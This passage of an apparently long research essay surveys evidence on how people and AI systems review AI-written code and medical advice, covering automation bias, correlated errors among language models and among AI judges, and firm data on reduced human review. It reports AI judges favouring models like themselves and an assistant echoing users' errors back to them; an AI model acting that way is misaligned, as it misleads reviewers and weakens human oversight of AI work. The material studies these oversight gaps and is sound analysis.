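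Reviewers can also miss problems because an AI hasn't flagged them. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The sample was tiny, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the result is a warning to software teams whose members approve changes because the AI reviewer had no comments.

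This may not depend on trust in machines in particular. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Warnings don't reliably help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

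*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

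Only half of the cases had faulty suggestions, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, twice the average. Even that figure includes physicians who may never have read the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The course did not fully protect participants, but the trial can't show whether it helped because all of them had taken it.

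Wrong advice does more harm when something appears to support it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 skin-disease questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their answers. The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

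When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where the sources seemed not to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they seemed to support it. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so cause and effect are unclear. Someone already inclined to accept an answer may read its sources generously. A reviewer of AI-written code is in a similar position when the agent supplies a fluent explanation and a set of passing tests.

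Chanda and colleagues made physicians commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians who saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view deferred to it more. Reviewers of finished AI work seldom have the protection of answering first. A code reviewer almost always starts from the agent's solution and would have to work out an alternative deliberately.

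Reviewers can also use AI badly by trusting it too little. In an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed good advice, though the trial did not test why they gained so little. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial outside the laboratory of a chatbot that helps refer patients to specialists. Researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, but could not distinguish the notes of physicians who used it from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic setting, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a persuasive error.

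### Programmers checking AI-written code

The most relevant experiment for software is by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They analysed the work of 36 people who knew Python, each of whom had six short tasks to complete with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a "silent" fault that they missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

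Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In most of these failures, participants had checked the work before approving it. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. But in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the fault. In five of the 35 they did not understand the evidence, and in four more they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

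In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example did not necessarily reveal the error. To find it, a reviewer had to notice the missing subtraction in the code or think to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should have produced a balance of zero. One participant who relied on the automatic checks explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

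Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This fits the idea that more time improves detection but does not prove it, since fixing a fault also takes time. The six beginners resolved 16.7% of silent faults, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups are small, but the pattern supports giving review to skilled programmers rather than to people who are merely used to the tools.

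A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak. If the result holds up, people reviewing reliable agents would often be less alert to silent faults, because those agents' visible failures come far apart.

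Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary session length or the number of tasks. Participants caught 27.8% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51.4% in the last three, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. But they saw their results at the halfway point, and feedback was one of the things that prevented the decline in Mackworth's test. Six tasks are also far fewer than a busy reviewer handles in a day.

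*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that did vary the code's complexity. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision to a piece of code, and the developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. Complexity is not the same as size, but agents that submit large, intricate changes probably add to both problems.

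Singh and colleagues also told some developers that a person had written the revision and others that an AI had, but this made no clear difference. Other experiments suggest that an AI label can make people more careful. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), participants who knew that a language model had written the code were better at checking and repairing it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code when it was complex, although the distance their eyes jumped between points, a rough measure of thoroughness, did not change.

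Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more faults. Their participants also saw labelled and unlabelled code side by side. If agents write nearly all of a company's code, nearly all the code would carry the label, and any extra care the label prompts may fade.

An AI assistant does not necessarily help reviewers find the most serious faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automated review to start from. With the automated review, they found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time, according to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). Their attention was drawn to the places the automated review had marked. Current models are much stronger than those of 2024 and may mark more useful places, but a reviewer who looks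 mainly at those places will still miss faults elsewhere.

### Loss of skill

These experiments measure people while they have the AI's help, but people may also lose skill over months of supervising it. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez examines. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors, who found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

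This was an observational study. Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI, and Sánchez lists other possible explanations, including seasonal variation, changes already under way and differences between the patients. The last is a serious concern because, once the centres had the system, they did only some procedures without it. If doctors tended to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the rest would fall even if the doctors had lost no skill. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower detection, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

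Even if the decline is real, it may reflect habit more than lost ability. Doctors who are used to waiting for a marker may search less actively when there is none, and might recover quickly. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured loss of diagnostic skill after using AI. The evidence for the same technology's benefits is stronger. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI assistance raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

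For code, the evidence so far is mostly testimony. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI. If that is common, it would affect future reviewers as well as current ones. Companies usually draw reviewers from people who have written a lot of code, so fewer people might become good enough to take over, leaving review to those who learned before the agents arrived.

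### From the laboratory to the workplace

Experimenters need frequent faults so that they have enough to count. In the test set of Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of suggestions were wrong. In the trial with ChatGPT-4o, half of the cases given to one group had faulty advice, and two-thirds of the tasks in the programming experiment began with faulty code. Reviewers meet bad work less often than this in practice, so the experiments may understate the chance that they accept a particular piece of it. A reviewer whose agent has been right 200 times in a row has little reason to suspect a fault, while frequent errors put people on guard. After seeing the first results, one programmer suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions".

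Volunteers also have less to lose than professionals. Another programmer admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. A reviewer responsible for a bank's payments would presumably take more care, but motivation has limits, since the low-prevalence effect persists in radiologists and security officers. Time pressure also makes it harder for professionals to be careful. Dissanayake and colleagues set no quota, whereas a reviewer with a queue falls further behind with every extra minute spent on an item.

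Professional tools and procedures can make a larger difference. Software companies have extensive tests, records of past faults and colleagues who can answer questions, but the programmers in the experiment had little of this. In medicine, radiologists in a large Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers when they used AI, despite the automation bias seen in small experiments. Laboratory results show ways review can fail, but they don't give a miss rate that a company could apply to its own reviewers.

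These experiments also don't show whether concentrating review makes these failures worse, because none of them gave the same queue of AI work to two people in one condition and ten in another. Wolfe and colleagues tried pairs of searchers, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared double screening with the use of planted test cases, but giving each item a second look is different from giving each reviewer a smaller share of the items. A direct test would hold the fault rate and total work constant, divide the work among different numbers of equally skilled people, and run for weeks.

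Until someone runs it, the existing results suggest that dividing a queue among more people would affect each problem differently. Each reviewer could work in shorter sessions, which should reduce the vigilance decrement. Faults would be just as rare, however, and each reviewer would have fewer chances to learn what one looks like. If 1% of 1,000 changes a month are faulty, two reviewers sharing them equally will each receive about five faulty changes, and ten reviewers will each receive about one. Automation bias could go either way, since a reviewer with fewer items has more time to form an independent view, but may also know the code less well and rely more on the agent's explanation.

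## Experiments on mistakes that reviewers share

Experiments can measure how often a second reviewer, human or AI, misses the same faults as the first. The best-known experiment is about writing programs, not reviewing them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method Eckhardt and Lee had analysed, in which separately written versions of a program vote on each answer.

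### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

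Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The shared faults appeared at both universities, so classmates influencing one another can't explain them.

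Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. Others considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' mathematics, not the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

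Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. The reply gives one side of the dispute, but it also cites a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method close to the critics' own, which again rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

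Voting still helped a great deal. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average program failed in 0.07% of cases and the average group of three failed in 0.004%.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of AI agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. The overlap looks smaller than among the students, partly because a single poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected figure. The programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, against 5 expected.

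Agents from different companies made the same mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it could not help when two of the three had this fault.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

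Researchers usually measure shared mistakes in language models with multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see when two models choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models in two large sets of results and counted how often their answers matched on questions both got wrong. In one set, with 71 models and four options per question, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if models chose at random among the three wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

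The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Some are more tempting, so even people who had never met would probably choose the same wrong option more often than chance. Still, models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often than others, which suggests that shared origins matter. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

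Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. For each question they multiplied the probabilities that the two models gave to each option, added up the products, and averaged the totals over all questions. This is the observed agreement. They then calculated the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy whose wrong answers fall evenly across the options. The similarity score is

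(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, the score is about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

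Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a more capable model from another company 67%. An AI system reviewing another's code may likewise approve a mistake it would have made itself. The study shows a correlation, and the researchers note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

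Later studies reached similar results with newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

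By this measure, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and at the same correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. This measure is separate from the effective number of reviewers, so a company could have ten reviewers with equal workloads and still get only two or three independent opinions.

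Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same questions. That comparison favors people, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct. Kohli also warns that the overlap in mistakes may differ in code review.

One possible remedy for shared mistakes is a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models whose internal workings are open to inspection. They applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to tell whether it treated a claim as true, then counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. When the paired models came from different families, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false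 claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

The benefit was small because joint misses also depend on how good each checker is. The same arithmetic applies to people. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, and 19.5% get past both. If the company replaces one of them with an outsider who misses 60%, and the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, about 20% get past both, so the outsider's different way of looking at the code does not quite make up for the lost skill.

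Correlations between pairs of reviewers can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as would be expected from those correlations. No vote among the models could have solved these problems. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. But Chen found a similar excess on programming problems, which were graded by running the code.

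### People who share training or an AI assistant

None of these experiments measured whether two people reviewing the same AI-written code miss the same faults. There is good reason to think they often would, since two senior engineers may have learned the system from the same predecessor, use the same checklist and ask the same AI assistant where to look. If the checklist leaves out the handling of refunds and the assistant doesn't mention it, the second reviewer may overlook it just as the first did. But a checklist also makes each reviewer less likely to forget what is on it, and that benefit may outweigh the loss of variety between reviewers.

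The most direct evidence on a shared assistant comes from medicine and points partly the other way. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical trainees to diagnose lung cancer from scans. After a lecture and a short workshop, each trainee classified the same 30 scans as benign or malignant. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have AI help during the workshop, the diagnosis, both or neither. All the help came from the same system, which classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers then simulated committees of three trainees deciding by majority vote, and compared the results with what independent mistakes would have produced.

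| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, committees fell 5.1 percentage points short of the level expected if their members' errors were independent. When the trainees had the same AI assistant during diagnosis, the gap shrank to 2.3 points, probably because unaided trainees failed on the same hard scans and the AI helped with many of them. Trainees who had AI help only during diagnosis chose a different classification from the AI's in two-thirds of the cases where it was wrong.

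Part of the improvement is because more accurate committees have fewer mistakes to share. Compared with independent committees, the real ones made 21% more errors without AI, 15% more with AI during diagnosis and 22% more with AI in both phases. The shared assistant made the committees much more accurate, but by this measure it had little consistent effect on how much their members' mistakes overlapped. The excess was largest, at 32%, for committees of trainees who had AI help only in the workshop. These trainees had all learned from the same AI-marked examples and then worked alone, so the result is some evidence that shared training makes people's mistakes more alike.

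These trainees were beginners, and the system they used was more accurate than they were. Expert reviewers have less to gain from an assistant. In code review, the assistant may also be the model that wrote the code, whereas the AI in this experiment had no part in making the scans.

There is little evidence on experts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three AI models' errors in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both say 50% make the same error whatever happens. Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The site's group forecasts later moved towards the models' answers, but general movement towards the true outcome accounted for the shift. The analysis had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the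 size it estimated, and the Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models because they were more accurate.

Other experiments show that people vary in how they treat the same assistant's mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court rulings against defendants who had not responded caught most of an AI assistant's errors but relied on some. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, found that people who saw the AI's two leading answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. Even so, they were no less accurate than people without help on the questions the AI got wrong. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer seemed less likely to over-rely on it. These results concern individual mistakes, and a company would also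 need to know how often two reviewers accept the same one.

Mistakes can pass from the reviewer to the assistant as well. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in a survival exercise and then consulted an AI assistant. The assistant's advice repeated some of their errors, and the more it repeated, the worse their final rankings were. A reviewer who wrongly tells an assistant that a change looks fine before asking for its opinion may therefore get the same mistake back. Two reviewers with different first impressions might get different bad advice from the same assistant. Their mistakes would then be less alike, but neither reviewer would have had an independent check.

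### Reviewers with separate assignments

Reviewers should share fewer mistakes if they look for different things or have different information, as the readers and testers of the railway programs did. Anthropic has several narrowly focused AI agents review each change to its code. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that these agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no figures for how often they miss the same faults. Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code and is also its main reviewer, so the author and the reviewers may share weaknesses.

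Kohli's finding about prompts may not apply to Anthropic's agents, because Kohli asked the same question in different words, whereas the agents have different jobs. But agents with separate jobs duplicate little of each other's work. If one looks only for exposed passwords and another only for errors in access rights, each kind of fault gets only one specialist reader, and a fault outside every agent's assignment may get none.

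Anthropic could test its claim by planting known faults in copies of real changes, including some faults that no agent is assigned to look for. It would run each agent separately, record which faults it missed, and compare the share that all of them missed with the share expected from their individual miss rates if the agents' misses were independent. Giving the same changes to an equal number of general-purpose agents would show whether narrow assignments cause any difference. The company already tries to slip malicious changes past new review agents, and people re-examine a sample of automated approvals, so it may have some of the data. Human re-examination can't reveal faults that people and Claude both overlook, so finding those would require records of what later went wrong.

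The test would need many planted faults. If two agents each miss 10% of faults independently, the company should expect one joint miss among 100 planted faults, with about an 8% chance of three or more. Among 1,000, it should expect ten, and thirty would be strong evidence of a shared blind spot. Rarer failures need far larger tests. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Anthropic could show that its specialised agents miss fewer of the same faults than general ones do, but no practical number of planted faults could show that they share no blind spots.

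## What company records and developer surveys show

When a company reviews code through a site such as GitHub, the site records who submitted each change, who reviewed it, how long the review took and whether the reviewer commented. Researchers have used these records to track how review changed as AI took over more of the programming. Unlike the laboratory experiments on fatigue, the records cover professionals doing their jobs for months or years, but they don't show how carefully anyone read the code. Researchers ask reviewers about that directly in surveys, but the answers depend on reviewers' memories and on how honestly they judge themselves.

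### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

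Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come just from engineers splitting their work into smaller pieces. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By their main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, and the data can't show whether AI caused that too.

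The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers left a written comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half without comment throughout.

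These percentages understate the change because the total more than tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026, and applying the percentages to those totals gives roughly these numbers:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

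The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Silent approvals nearly tripled in total and about doubled per reviewer. This matches He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

If people had read twice as many changes with the same care, and the changes had been as faulty as before, they should have written about twice as many comments. Either they read less carefully or they found less to comment on, perhaps because the AI reviewer had already raised the smaller points. The records don't show which.

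Through most of 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took increasingly long to go from first commit (a saved change) to merge. The cut-off for that group peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. For pull requests on which a person commented, the cut-off peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The company therefore got faster by sending fewer changes to careful human review rather than by speeding up that review. Late in the period, it also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review, which gave more control to whoever decided which changes qualified.

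The records show no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. However, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. The data did not cover outages, so a rise in serious failures could have gone unnoticed.

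### Slower review at hundreds of companies

Few companies have unlimited AI budgets and a public target. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied a much broader group, using data from Jellyfish, whose software helps businesses monitor their engineering teams. The data combine code changes and reviews with task lists, calendars, staff records and the use of AI tools. They compared firms that adopted AI agents at different times, assuming that the firms' output would otherwise have followed similar paths. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long security, legal and purchasing checks took, which should have little to do with a firm's growth. That is reasonable, although a firm that rushes those checks may be changing other things too.

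*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study whose November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, but completed tasks rose by only 13.7%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviews took longer.

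The size of the gap between code written and work completed is uncertain. In their August version, which used data from 718 firms up to March 2026, Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed tasks and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Their November estimate is above 12%. The difference may be because agents improved in the extra five months, firms learned to use them better, or the sample changed. Review became slower in both versions.

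These firms seem to have responded differently from the company that He and colleagues studied. They moved labour from coding to review, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written that most teams cope with large amounts of AI code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version.

Part of the difference may come from who wrote the comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that comments per pull request rose by 35% and that AI tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the count includes the tools' comments, for every 100 comments before, there were 135 after, and people wrote about 104 of them, so human commenting would have barely increased. He and colleagues, by contrast,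 excluded AI comments. But reviewers also asked for changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, and AI tools took part in only 10.8%. That is probably too few to explain the increase, so people seem to have sent more work back.

In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that a company can't remove the bottleneck by hiring, because its capacity to review each part of a system depends on how many people understand that part. The figure supports the case for expert reviewers, but it doesn't show whether others could have done the reviews, because many companies automatically send changes to the people who already know the code.

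The bottleneck also gives companies a reason to weaken review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Companies could speed up review with better tools and smaller changes, but they could also do it by approving changes automatically, and the recorded time to approval would fall in either case.

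Review is only one of the human steps that can hold up AI-written code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar loss between writing code and delivering software in separate data. Autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by only 30%, according to Pipeline Mag. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below one means that more AI adds little unless human effort grows too. That effort also includes deciding what to build and preparing releases, so the whole loss can't be put down to review. At Meta, too, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling as the volume of code grows, as Houck (2026) notes in *What are code reviews even for?*

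Incidents can fall even as engineers merge more changes. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) reports that the average engineer at the company Imprint merges four times as many pull requests as two years earlier, while incidents fell by 42% from one half-year to the next and critical incidents by 78%. The company is reporting its own success, has no comparison group, and measures output and incidents over different periods. Still, incident counts are closer to the harm that review should prevent than comments or merge times are.

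### Who does the reviewing

None of this shows that review has become more concentrated. The number of reviewers grew by half at the company with the productivity target, and the share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14% in Chen and Stratton's August data, according to Pipeline Mag. A larger pool can still leave most approvals with the same few people, though. He et al. reported medians because a few very busy reviewers distorted the averages, so the load was clearly uneven, but this doesn't show that it became more uneven.

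Lists of code owners, whom GitHub automatically asks for reviews, show more directly how review moves between people. In *Automated Code Review Assignments*, Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025) examined 844,492 pull requests in 222 popular projects that had adopted such a list, with data up to October 2024. They compared the named owners with people who had written at least 5% of a file's lines. They also fitted trends before and after each project adopted its list, and looked for a sudden jump on the adoption date.

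Named owners abruptly began reviewing, approving and merging more at that point. Over the following year, they did more of this work per pull request than before, while owners by contribution, the people who had written much of the code, reviewed less. The projects had 10,287 named owners and 34,701 owners by contribution, and some people were presumably in both groups. This suggests that review moved towards a smaller group, although Lulla and colleagues did not calculate how evenly its members shared the work.

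Of the 645 valid ownership lists that Lulla and colleagues found among GitHub's 10,000 most popular projects, 244 consisted of a single rule assigning every file to the same owner or owners. That owner might be one person or a large team. Named owners took part in only a moderate share of the pull requests that touched their files, so the lists did not give them complete control.

The lists may not have caused the whole jump. Named owners also began writing more code when their projects adopted the lists, and automatic review requests do not obviously explain that. Some projects may have drawn up a list just as those people were taking on a larger role. Merge times grew more slowly than before or fell, so assigning reviews to named people did not create an obvious bottleneck. But most of the data come from before capable coding agents, when named owners had much less to read.

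Faults in AI-written code can also lead companies to restrict who may approve it. In an interview with Chen and Stratton, reported by Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer said that only one senior engineer could approve changes to the junior's project and had time to look at the junior's work about once a week. After AI-written changes caused outages, the company also began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code. Such a rule may well catch faults, but it adds work for the people who are already hardest to reach. This account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how often companies restrict approval in this way.

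*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-written code in open-source projects received more independent review than human-written code if the developer who started the agent counted as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counted as the author. This developer chose the task and instructed the agent but didn't write the code. They were the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

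In their data, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share without human review rose to 32%. Open-source maintainers may have become more cautious, while the company had a target to meet and AI reviewers to take over the work. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. More changes may therefore get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

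In Raida's data from the same early period, projects merged 81.2% of agent-written pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those that involved several people, according to Help Net Security. The two sets of changes differed, since single reviewers mostly handled new features and groups mostly handled fixes. The data also do not cover what happened after the decision to merge, so a careless sole reviewer and a careful pair could have the same merge rate while letting through very different numbers of faults.

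### AI reviewers and the people who remain

More than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. Faster feedback can attract more submissions, so agents may not relieve the few people with authority to merge. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced Copilot's reviewer in February 2025. In these projects the AI comments on a change, and a human maintainer still decides whether to merge it.

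Submissions and the maintainers' review workload both rose sharply at first. Later, people submitted fewer and smaller pull requests, while automated accounts kept submitting more. Maintainers handled people's pull requests more efficiently than before but took longer over the automated ones. Most of these accounts were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to carry out routine updates. AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of pull requests, so the study is better evidence about the effects of AI reviewers than about the burden of AI-written code.

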